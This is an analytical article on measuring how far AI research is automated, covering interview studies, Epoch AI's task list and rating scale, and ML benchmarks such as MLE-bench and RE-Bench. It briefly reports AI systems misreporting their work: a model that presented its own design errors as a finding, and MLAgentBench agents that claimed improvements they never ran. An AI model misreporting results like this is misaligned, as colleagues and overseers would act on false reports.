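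Several participants mentioned the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. One laboratory researcher assumed that it would double every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, or 20 months, which points to the spring of 2027. This forecast applies to well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and doesn't predict when AI will choose good research directions. Field's later account of the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), notes that the trend is becoming harder to measure because it is difficult to build a set of tasks that take people several days. The time horizon, the most popular milestone, may therefore stop being clearly measurable before it reaches 40 hours.

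Field argues that AI systems have passed some of the other milestones since the interviews. He cites results that match the best human competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but one participant had already mentioned these during the interviews. His other examples are closer to research. The company Sakana built a system whose papers passed peer review at a workshop, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built an agent that repeatedly changes training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. Karpathy's agent carries out much of the research cycle described earlier, but a person still decided what it should work on.

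The larger disagreement was about recursive improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, and so on. Nearly all participants accepted that AI can help improve AI, but many doubted that the improvements would compound.

Whether research speedups from AI compound depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation takes the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months, and so on. If each generation takes twice as much research as the last, a new one still takes 12 months every time. AI could be doing all the research in both cases, so automating every task would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion.

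Skeptical participants had several reasons for expecting progress to slow. Compute came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Some thought AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste that wouldn't come from continuing current methods. But by Field's count, 12 of the 21 who addressed the question expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

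### What an invited sample can show

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which probably widened the range of views. But people who have written about an idea, or who accept an invitation to discuss it, are more likely than other researchers to take it seriously.

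A sample like this is good for collecting reasons. One person can point out that producing ideas and recognizing good ones are different skills, and the distinction is useful even if few others have thought of it. But these 25 interviews, like Owen's eight, can't show how common a view is, and agreement on a date is weak evidence that the date is right. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about consensus.

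Field and colleagues report that all but two of the 25 experts they interviewed were comfortable discussing or speculating about an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and that the two exceptions disliked the term. They also found skepticism about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 transcripts. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) repeated the results less carefully, calling the interviews a survey in which all but two of the experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

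Even within the sample, the counts depend on how the analysts sorted the answers. Field and colleagues write that two participants clearly dismissed recursive improvement, but elsewhere that all but one thought it possible. They report in the abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did. The first author grouped the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions on several questions. As in Owen's study, a second reader might have sorted the answers differently, so small differences in these counts mean little.

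Current laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided and more often expected major obstacles. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as a huge search over the decisions that affect a model's performance.

With only seven laboratory researchers and nine academics, chance alone could produce a large gap between the groups. For example, if six laboratory researchers and four academics had called the path clear, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the two groups thought alike.

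Working at a laboratory could affect someone's answers. Laboratory researchers have better evidence than outsiders because they see new models months earlier, and some of them have watched skeptical predictions fail. But people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join a laboratory, and their employers have to convince investors that progress will continue. Participants said that colleagues tended to think alike and that laboratory leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. The seven employees' opinions may therefore be far from independent.

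Academics face pressures in the opposite direction. One PhD student said talking about an intelligence explosion at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory researcher thought academics might also worry about losing funding. Correcting only for bias at the laboratories would wrongly treat academics' answers as neutral.

Former laboratory employees offer a partial check because they have seen the work from inside but no longer depend on the employer. The four in this sample had mixed views, but four people are too few to separate the effects of experience from those of employment, and people who leave may differ from those who stay.

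Laboratory employees' testimony is most useful for what they have observed directly, such as which tasks they now give to AI and how often they have to correct it. Their forecasts for the field depend much more on assumptions that outsiders can examine just as well. But confidentiality limits even the direct evidence. Forethought's interviewers promised not to ask for specific details of current work, which might have been the most informative part. Anonymity helps people speak freely but prevents readers from checking what they say. Similar cautions apply to OpenAI's interviews with its own staff.

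More volunteers would not remove these problems. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research. This is good evidence that concern is widespread at those companies, but employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, so we can't infer from it what share of employees expect AI research to be automated.

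### Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views on the future of AI research mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that the groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. They describe four such pictures, all compatible with AI taking over most coding.

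| Picture | What happens after AI takes over coding |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over the remaining tasks too, and each improvement speeds up the next |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more tasks, but research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding, and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do, such as starting new research programs or operating data centers, limit the overall pace |
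| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central |

For example, the models of mid-2025 were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. A participant who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. One who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would jump once engineers improved it. Both would have expected the weakness, so seeing it would not change either person's mind.

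The two sides would also disagree about evidence of success, each reading it in line with its own expectations. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, one side expects researchers to spend the time saved on automating the rest. The other side replies that the automated tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so finishing them only brings researchers sooner to the ones AI can't do. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the automated tasks are representative of the remaining ones, and counting more automated tasks can't settle that.

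Fast progress on the lower rungs of the ladder fits all four pictures, but AI systems that repeatedly chose productive research directions would be hard to reconcile with the view that judgment is a lasting bottleneck. Toner and colleagues warn that such evidence may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. Distinguishing explosion from fizzle would also require knowing whether the methods for training AI were improving faster, since researchers could automate many tasks without speeding up that improvement.

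The expanding pie creates a problem for studies that rate tasks. Suppose researchers list 50 tasks today, and three years later AI can do all of them. Judging by the list, research would look fully automated, but the researchers might by then be spending their days on work nobody had thought to include. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend tracking whether people keep taking on new kinds of hard-to-automate work as AI takes over the old kinds, which requires continually updating the list.

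## Epoch AI's 2026 list of more than sixty rated tasks

Toner and colleagues wanted someone to track AI research work with a list that is updated as the work changes. In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho published a first attempt at such a list. They include more than sixty tasks, compared with Owen's eight, and rate how much of each task AI does today on a scale from 0 to 5.

The three researchers compiled the tasks from a literature review and their own brainstorming. They also chose the ratings themselves, and call them "quite subjective". The post introducing the list appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI uses for more opinionated or informal pieces, with a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the institute's.

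### Why O*NET was too coarse

Denain, Kwon and Ho found nearly all the tasks in O*NET's entry for computer research scientists too broad to be useful, and O*NET has no more detailed description. They consider this understandable, because the people who built O*NET had to map the whole US economy and did so before large language models existed.

Broad tasks are hard to rate consistently. If AI gets better at fixing bugs but no better at choosing experiments, a rater has to decide how much that should raise the score for "analyze problems to develop solutions". Two raters could decide differently even if they agree about what AI can do.

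A finer list would have uses besides ratings. Researchers could report how much AI speeds them up on each task, and companies could sort records of their AI use by tasks such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". Anthropic has since applied the rating scale to its own work records.

### Six categories, from Decide to Communicate

The list covers the research workflow of a leading AI company in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has its own inputs and outputs, which the table below illustrates with the sparse attention project. The examples are not Epoch AI's wording.

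| Category | What the researcher starts with | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A complaint that long documents use too much compute, and earlier papers on the problem | A decision to work on attention |
| Design | That decision | A plan that fixes which tokens to keep, which model to use and what to compare it with |
| Build | The plan | Working code and a test of speed and quality |
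| Run | The code, the model and the test | Measurements |
| Analyze | The measurements | An explanation of why quality fell on long texts |
| Communicate | The explanation | A report that colleagues can use to decide whether to try the idea at a larger scale |

Communicate fills a gap in Owen's table, which has no rating for communication.

Denain, Kwon and Ho use the category Run as their worked example. It includes carrying out training runs and deploying finished systems to the public. Its input might be a benchmark with all its supporting software, and its output might be a set of final results. They divide it into three subcategories.

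| Subcategory | Work involved |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Monitoring runs | Watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they appear, and getting the run back on course |
| 4.2 Hardware infrastructure operations | Keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults |
| 4.3 Inference reliability engineering | Keeping the service that runs finished models for users stable and fast, and restoring it when it fails |

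Each subcategory contains individual tasks, whose descriptions and ratings are in a companion document. The post itself explains the method but does not discuss the score of any single task.

Owen's list has only two tasks at this stage and nothing like inference reliability. Inference reliability work keeps a product available to customers, so automating it might save a company a lot of money without speeding up its research. It matters for research if the same service runs the agents that researchers use, because an outage would stop their work too. A total over all the tasks would mix work that improves AI systems with work that keeps existing ones running.

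Denain, Kwon and Ho also considered organizing the tasks by stage of model development: pre-training (a model's main training on large amounts of data), post-training and inference. They decided against it because many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages and others would fit under none.

### The scale from AL0 to AL5

Epoch AI's scale has six automation levels. The examples in the table are again illustrations from the sparse attention project, not ratings from the list.

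| Level | Name | What AI does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | The researcher and her manager agree on how many chips the project gets |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work is done or who does it | She asks a model to explain a term in a paper, then plans the experiment herself |
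| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task in a meaningful way, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything | She writes the new attention function with AI suggestions and reads every line |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | AI writes the function and its tests, and she chooses which tokens to keep and connects the code to the training program |
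| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a working sparse version, corrects one of the agent's choices and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent watches the run overnight and restarts it after a machine fails |

AL1 to AL3 are degrees of partial automation, and AL5 is full automation. AL4 is in between, because AI does most of the work but still needs a supervisor.

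The levels describe how much of a task AI does now, not how much it could do. A task may be at AL0 because AI is bad at it, or because cost or company rules keep people from using AI that could do it. Denain, Kwon and Ho define AL0 to include both AI that people don't use and AI that adds nothing.

The scale also doesn't measure time saved. The agent in the earlier example could count as AL4, yet it saved less than an hour because its code took five hours to verify. A researcher who writes the same code herself with AI suggestions is at AL2, but she finishes in three hours instead of six.

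The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is particularly hard to apply. Suppose an agent builds the sparse version from a one-paragraph request, and the researcher corrects it four times. One rater could call this supervision with corrections (AL4), while another could say that she directed the agent closely and made the important decisions herself (AL3). The post doesn't report how closely the three authors' judgments agreed. Raters didn't agree closely even when using the more precise threshold in Eloundou and colleagues' rubric.

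Denain, Kwon and Ho were also judging the practices of leading AI companies largely from outside. Denain and Ho are researchers at Epoch AI, while Kwon works on reducing catastrophic risks from AI and previously worked on language models at LG AI Research. They can try public models on research tasks, but people at the leading companies know better which tools their colleagues use and how often the results need correcting. The three ask these people for corrections and suggest that companies could replace the ratings with internal tests.

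### When to split a task

Writing code could be listed as one task or divided into twenty. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever they thought AI could plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

Debugging is a good candidate for splitting into separate tasks. If AI learned to fix reproducible bugs years before it could find silent errors, which give wrong results without an error message, a single rating for debugging would be too low for one part and too high for the other. Writing a function and writing its tests could stay one task if AI became able to do both at about the same time.

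Applying the rule requires a forecast. A person has reason to split debugging into separate tasks if they expect AI to master some kinds ten years before others, but not if they expect it to master all kinds in the same year. So how the list divides work into tasks depends partly on beliefs about automation, even though forecasters hope to learn about automation from the list.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split research judgment into narrower tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a set of data and training steps). A recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can use a great deal of compute. A researcher might trust AI to suggest recipes but not to decide which one deserves the large run. If the list had only one entry for research taste, someone who disagreed with its rating couldn't specify which of these decisions they thought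 was misjudged.

### How the count changes when the work does not

Denain, Kwon and Ho hope that a better version of the ratings could provide a number to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks AI has automated. That number depends heavily on how one counts. An example is a 40-hour project with five tasks, using invented hours and levels.

| Task | Hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 2 | AL1 |
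| Plan the experiment | 6 | AL2 |
| Write and debug the code | 20 | AL4 |
| Monitor the runs | 4 | AL4 |
| Interpret the results | 8 | AL2 |

AI leads on two of the five tasks, or 40%. But those two take up 24 of the 40 hours, so the share is 60% when measured by hours.

If "interpret the results" were split into checking the measurements, finding the cause of a surprising result and deciding what to try next, all still at AL2, the list would have seven tasks. AI would lead on two of them, and the share by count would fall to 29%. If the coding were split into three AL4 tasks instead, AI would lead on four of the seven.

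| Version of the list | AL4 or above, by count | AL4 or above, by hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five original tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Interpretation split into three | 29% | 60% |
| Coding split into three | 57% | 60% |

The project, the researcher and the AI system are the same in all three rows. Epoch AI's list divides judgment tasks more finely, so a simple count gives them more weight. If AI does little of that work, its share by count will be lower than on a list with one entry for taste.

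The share by hours can also change if the parts of a task have different levels. Suppose the 20 hours of coding consist of 8 hours writing code and 7 fixing obvious errors, both at AL4, plus 5 hours looking for silent errors at AL2. AI then leads on three of seven tasks, or 43%, and on 19 of 40 hours, or about 48%. The old figure of 60% was too high because the single rating for coding included the 5 hours that AI did not lead.

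Weighting by hours is unreliable because automation changes the hours. In the original five-task example, if supervising AI takes a quarter of the time people used to spend on the AL4 work, those 24 hours shrink to 6 and the whole project shrinks to 22. If analysts then measured the weights again, they would find AI leading on 27% of the hours, down from 60%, even though it still led the same tasks. Keeping the original hours as weights avoids this, but those weights go out of date as researchers take on new kinds of work.

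Supervision also reduces the speed-up. By Amdahl's law, automating 60% of the hours would make the project 2.5 times as fast, but 6 hours of supervision reduce that to about 1.8 times.

The choice of threshold also matters. If a stricter rater puts the coding at AL3, the share at AL4 or above drops from 60% to 10% of the hours, and from 40% to 20% of the tasks. Averaging the levels avoids a threshold but treats every step between levels as equally large. Raising all five tasks by one level and raising a single task from AL0 to AL5 both add one point to the average, but they would affect the project very differently.

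### Tasks that are missing and tasks AI may not need

Even a carefully weighted share leaves out any work that isn't on the list. Stanford's TaskNet project offers one way to check for such gaps. According to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, the researchers interviewed 132 people in six occupations and condensed their 2,726 task descriptions into 202 statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing entry.

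The TaskNet researchers then compared both lists with reports from workers whose interviews they hadn't used to build TaskNet. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks these workers reported, and TaskNet 89%. When the researchers used the new lists to estimate exposure to AI, some estimates rose and others fell, so a more complete list doesn't reliably make work look harder or easier to automate.

Nobody seems to have published such a check for the Epoch AI list, but it would be fairly simple. Researchers at AI companies could describe what they did in a week, and someone could count how many of those tasks the list contained. Even TaskNet, which started from workers' own accounts, missed about one task in nine, so a list drawn from literature and brainstorming probably has gaps too.

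The list may also contain tasks that AI would never have to do. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo that summarizes key takeaways, which people need but AI systems might not, because they might share results in other ways. Some tasks could therefore stay at a low level of automation while AI research as a whole became almost fully automated. The authors also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list of human tasks would then miss the important changes.

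For both reasons, the share of automated tasks doesn't measure the distance to an intelligence explosion. Forecasters could use it that way only if they knew which tasks AI must take over for progress to accelerate sharply, and Denain, Kwon and Ho don't claim to know this. They point out that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be speeding up researchers' work.

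### Testing AI on Epoch's own work

Another way to judge a task is to give it to AI and grade the result. Ho had tried this on his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. He argued in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* for choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as AI improves.

Epoch AI expanded the idea that October. Researchers gave six AI models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

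The graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, written out as a list of requirements for each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

A model can meet 65% of the requirements without completing 65% of the tasks. If there are five tasks with 20 requirements each, a model that meets 13 on every task scores 65% and finishes none of them. One that meets all 20 on three tasks and only five on the other two combined also scores 65% but finishes three tasks. The real result was much closer to the first case. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

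The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest ones. In research design, models could propose promising directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models under study so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This design mistake carried into the analysis, so a reader who trusted the summary would have learned something false. A single rating for "research design" would combine proposing directions, which AI did well, with designing experiments, which it had trouble with.

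Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, which fits what Owen's participants expected in 2024. In one graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still made a chart with too much information to be clear, while a human designer made a simple one. Graphic design has little to do with AI research, however.

The test and the rating scale measure different things. A model had one attempt and no help, so it could pass only by working at AL5. At AL4 a person corrects the work before approving it, so a task that every model failed could still be at AL4 if someone had time to fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the failed outputs can be useful, but somebody has to find and repair each error.

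They had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but makes progress harder to see. If a model scored 65% on each of the 11 remaining tasks and 100% on the removed one, including the removed task would raise the model's average from 65% to about 68%. If Epoch AI kept replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the institute's work.

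In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met the standard for employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

Eleven tasks can check only a small part of a list of more than sixty, and most of the eleven came from the work of an institute that studies AI but doesn't build it. Research design is the closest match to the list. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a separate Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement.

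## Benchmarks that score machine learning work with a number

Epoch AI's graders had to compare every output with a list of requirements, which takes staff time whenever they test a new model. Many benchmarks of machine learning work avoid this by using tasks whose results a program can score with a number, such as a trained model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen or a program's running time.

Choosing tasks for these benchmarks also classifies research work, because it leaves out work that doesn't produce a numerical score. MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, which appeared in 2023 and 2024, each had their own rules for which tasks to include.

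### MLAgentBench and the research loop

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes machine learning research as a loop in which a researcher chooses a method, runs an experiment, looks at the result and changes the method to improve the result. Owen built his eight-task list from this loop, but it starts earlier, with the choice of a research direction. In MLAgentBench, the instructions set the goal, so the agent never has to decide what is worth improving.

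Each of the 13 tasks has a written description, some starter files and an evaluator. In one task, the agent gets a program that trains a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled pictures, and has to raise the classifier's accuracy. The agent can read and edit files and run programs. When it stops, the evaluator scores the final file.

Huang and colleagues chose tasks that varied in difficulty and age but all needed little compute, with programs that finish in minutes. They limited most agents to 50 actions and five hours per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if it improved on the starter program's result by at least 10%.

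In the 2024 revision of the paper, the best agent used Claude 3 Opus and succeeded in 37.5% of its attempts. Its average results were uneven across categories. Several of the tasks came from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions.

| Category | Tasks | What the evaluator measures | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied datasets | Classify pictures, film reviews and scientific papers | Accuracy | 58% |
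| Introductory Kaggle problems | Predict house prices; classify passengers of a fictional spaceship | Error or accuracy | 100% |
| Newer Kaggle challenges | Four problems, including the progression of Parkinson's disease | Error, or match with the right answer | 22% |
| Recent research problems | Predict the output of classic algorithms; train a language model on 10 million words | Error | 12.5% |
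| Code improvement | Make two existing programs run faster | Running time | 0% |

The best agent never reached the threshold on the two tasks scored by time, even though a timer is about as reliable as a grader can be. Being easy to check was not enough to make a task easy for this agent. Owen rated performance engineering as "unclear" that same year.

The 37.5% average is also less reliable than it looks. In at least three tasks, the agent had to write the model from scratch and had no starter result to improve on. In a comment apparently left in a table caption by mistake, someone asks how to compute an improvement in that case. Without those three tasks, the average falls to about 26%. On one of the research problems, the baseline itself has a 43% success rate, apparently because training results vary from run to run, while the best agent has a 25% success rate.

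Huang and colleagues point out that success was highest on older datasets and lowest on recent challenges that a model may not have seen in training. But the older Kaggle problems were introductory exercises, and the agent succeeded in seven of eight attempts at one of the newer challenges, so we can't tell from these results how much memorization helped.

Running all 13 tasks once with GPT-4-turbo cost about $60. At the agent's 26% success rate, about 3.4 of the 13 attempts would succeed, so each success cost about $18. At that price, Huang and colleagues could afford to run every agent eight times on each task. They put the expected cost of accomplishing a task at $231 because they divide the $60 for all 13 attempts by the success rate.

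Some agents in MLAgentBench claimed to have improved a model when they hadn't run the changed program. These claims don't affect the score because the evaluator checks only the final file. The benchmark therefore tests analysis only indirectly, through its effect on the agent's next change, and doesn't test communication at all. In a real project, colleagues might act on the false report.

The programs are also much simpler than those at an AI company. *FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticizes MLAgentBench because most of its tasks consist of a single file. An agent that can improve such a program may still struggle with a change that affects many parts of a large codebase.

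### MLE-bench and its complexity classes

A year later, OpenAI published a larger benchmark. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) took all of its tasks from Kaggle, starting with 5,673 finished competitions. Removing those run by Kaggle's users, which are checked less for quality, left 586. Engineers then reviewed the rest by hand and kept those relevant to present-day machine learning work. They dropped any whose grading they couldn't reproduce, or whose data they couldn't split sensibly into a training set and a test set. This left 75 competitions, plus seven for developing agents.

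Every Kaggle competition has a predefined metric, so the initial pool of 5,673 already excluded work that nobody knew how to score.

Chan and colleagues sorted the 75 competitions by how long they thought an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution.

| Complexity | Estimated time for an engineer | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
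| High | Over 10 hours | 15 |

The estimates leave out the time spent training models, so the complexity classes don't measure experiment compute. A competition that takes an hour of thought and two days of training has low complexity, and one that takes 12 hours of thought and ten minutes of training has high complexity. The classes don't directly measure judgment either, since someone could spend 12 hours choosing an approach or cleaning up files.

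A sensible solution may also be far from a winning one. MLE-bench gives an agent a medal if its result would have earned one on the competition's original leaderboard. In a competition with 2,000 teams, bronze requires finishing in the top 200 and gold in the top 14. In one with 80 teams, 32nd place is enough for bronze. A medal could therefore be harder to win on an easy problem that attracted thousands of skilled teams than on a difficult one that attracted few.

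Agents had 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. They had to train a separate model to make the predictions and couldn't look up solutions online. The human contestants often had weeks or months, but they worked with older tools.

The best agent at launch used OpenAI's o1-preview and won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. Its software, AIDE, was built for Kaggle and kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 0.8% with the agent software from MLAgentBench, which tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Because the same model scored more than ten times as high with better software, it is risky to read any of these percentages as the automatability of the work.

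Part of the score reflects whether the agent submitted a valid file. About 83% of o1-preview's attempts ended in a valid submission, compared with 55% of GPT-4o's. Among valid submissions, the medal rates were about 20% and 16%, so most of o1-preview's lead came from producing valid files more often. This fits a criticism in *FML-bench* that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats may draw attention away from core machine learning understanding. But pipelines are part of an engineer's job, so they matter for estimating how much of that job AI can do.

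Over half of o1-preview's medals were gold, possibly because a standard modern method beats almost everyone in some old competitions and does poorly in others. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well when a well-known approach solved the problem, but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes.

Trying again helped, but only up to a point. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. If each attempt had a 16.9% chance in every competition, the figure would be

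1 − (1 − 0.169)^8 ≈ 77%.

The real figure is much lower, which means that repeated attempts mostly won medals in the same competitions. Taking the best of eight attempts also requires knowing which one is best. MLE-bench can use its hidden test data to identify it, but a researcher with eight explanations for a surprising result has no answer key.

Finished competitions let researchers compare agents with people, but the winning solutions are often public. Chan and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4o had benefited from seeing them. It did no better on competitions it was more familiar with, and rewriting the descriptions to make them harder to recognize lowered its score only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They don't claim this will hold for later models.

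The MLE-bench paper acknowledges that the benchmark's competitions have clear problem statements, clean data and a metric to optimize, while in real AI research, working out the problem, the data and the metric is often part of the task. The paper calls for more benchmarks that are closer to the work of people who train large language models.

### RE-Bench and its normalized scores

METR's RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering environments, which human experts attempted for eight hours each. This gives a more controlled comparison with humans than a Kaggle leaderboard, where the hours each team spent are unknown.

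In each environment, the agent gets a starting solution and receives a normalized score for how much it improves on that solution. In an invented example based on the sparse attention project, the agent gets a working attention function that takes 400 milliseconds to process a set of texts, and has to make it as fast as possible without changing its output. The evaluator first compares the new function's output with the original's, so that a fast but wrong version gets no credit, and then measures the time.

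Suppose the designers' own optimized version takes 100 milliseconds, and the agent gets the time down to 200. Setting the starting solution at 0 and the designers' version at 1 gives

(400 − 200) / (400 − 100) ≈ 0.67.

A version that took 50 milliseconds would score about 1.17, so the designers' solution isn't an upper limit.

The same program would score 0.5 if the designers instead counted how many times each solution halves the running time, because the agent's halves it once and theirs halves it twice. It would score only 0.33 if they used speed, because the starting solution completes 2.5 runs per second, the agent's 5 and theirs 10.

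This matters when someone averages scores across environments. Suppose agent A reaches 200 milliseconds in each of two environments like this one, while agent B reaches 100 milliseconds in one and makes no progress in the other.

| Scale | Agent A's average | Agent B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Number of halvings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs per second | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Which agent is better depends on the scale. Human attempts help compare results within a single environment, because an agent that reaches 200 milliseconds has done worse than an expert who reaches 160 on any scale. But they don't show how to weigh improvements in different environments against each other.

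The eight-hour limit and set starting point exclude work that takes an expert a week and the choice of what to work on. In the invented environment, the designers also know that a much faster version exists, because they have written one. Kaggle's leaderboards likewise show that good solutions exist for the tasks in MLE-bench. Researchers usually don't know this about their own problems. When the researcher in the sparse attention project starts work, nobody knows whether any version will be good enough, and part of her job is deciding when to give up.

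### How the scoring selects the tasks

Benchmarks like these include only tasks that a program can score and for which the designers can afford many attempts. The sparse attention project shows how much research work these conditions exclude.

| Part of the project | Can a program score it? | Is it cheap enough to repeat? | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the attention code | Yes, with a timer and a check of the output | Yes, minutes on one chip | Yes |
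| Fine-tune a small model to recover lost quality | Yes, with hidden test texts | Yes, an afternoon on one machine | Yes |
| Find an error that gives no message | Only if the designer already knows where it is | Yes | Only with a known error |
| Decide whether the loss on long texts rules out the idea | No | Yes | No |
| Train a large model from scratch to test the idea | Yes, with the same tests | No, thousands of chips for weeks | No |
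| Choose to work on attention | No | No, the answer may take months | No |

The large training run is unsuitable as a benchmark task only because it takes too much compute. An attempt using 1,000 chips for two weeks takes 336,000 chip-hours, 14,000 times as many as one attempt in MLE-bench. Even with one chip per competition, a single pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 chip-hours, and Chan and colleagues usually made three passes to reduce the effect of chance. Interpreting the result on long texts takes little compute by comparison, but it has no automatic score.

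Because of this selection, the benchmarks can't show whether checkable or cheap tasks are easier to automate. That would require comparing AI's results on these tasks with its results on tasks that are hard to check or expensive to run, and the benchmarks contain almost none of those. A high score on MLE-bench shows at most that an agent does well on tasks that were already checkable and affordable.

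Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o no graphics chip, one, or two, and it won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions, differences small enough to be chance. The competitions come from a platform where many people work on a single free chip, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second chip in the logs they read. The result therefore applies to this agent on tasks that need little compute, and can't show how much compute matters for projects that wait weeks for a training run.

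The size of the resulting error depends on how well AI does on the tasks a benchmark leaves out. Suppose 40 of 100 research tasks can be scored automatically, and AI succeeds on 70% of those but only 20% of the other 60. A benchmark covering only the scorable tasks would show a 70% success rate, while the true rate across all 100 would be 40%. If AI then improved to 90% on the scorable tasks and not at all on the rest, the benchmark score would rise by 20 points and the true rate by only 8.

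AI may well improve faster on the automatically scored tasks used in benchmarks, because companies train models on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a program can recognize success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

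The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. That seems right about which tasks benchmarks include, but only evidence from real work can show how far the scores overstate AI's usefulness.

The selected tasks still cover a good deal of AI research. MLE-bench includes preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and finding out why a model performs badly. Owen's participants spent much of their time on work like this. Much AI research also aims to improve a number, such as a model's error or its speed. A benchmark built on such numbers can test that work fairly, but its score does not rate the whole job.

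### From scores to human hours

MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench use different scores, so their results are hard to compare. METR's time horizon avoids this by describing each task by how long it takes a person. Its original task suite combined RE-Bench, part of a collection called HCAST, and a set of very short tasks, all intended to capture skills needed for research or software engineering.

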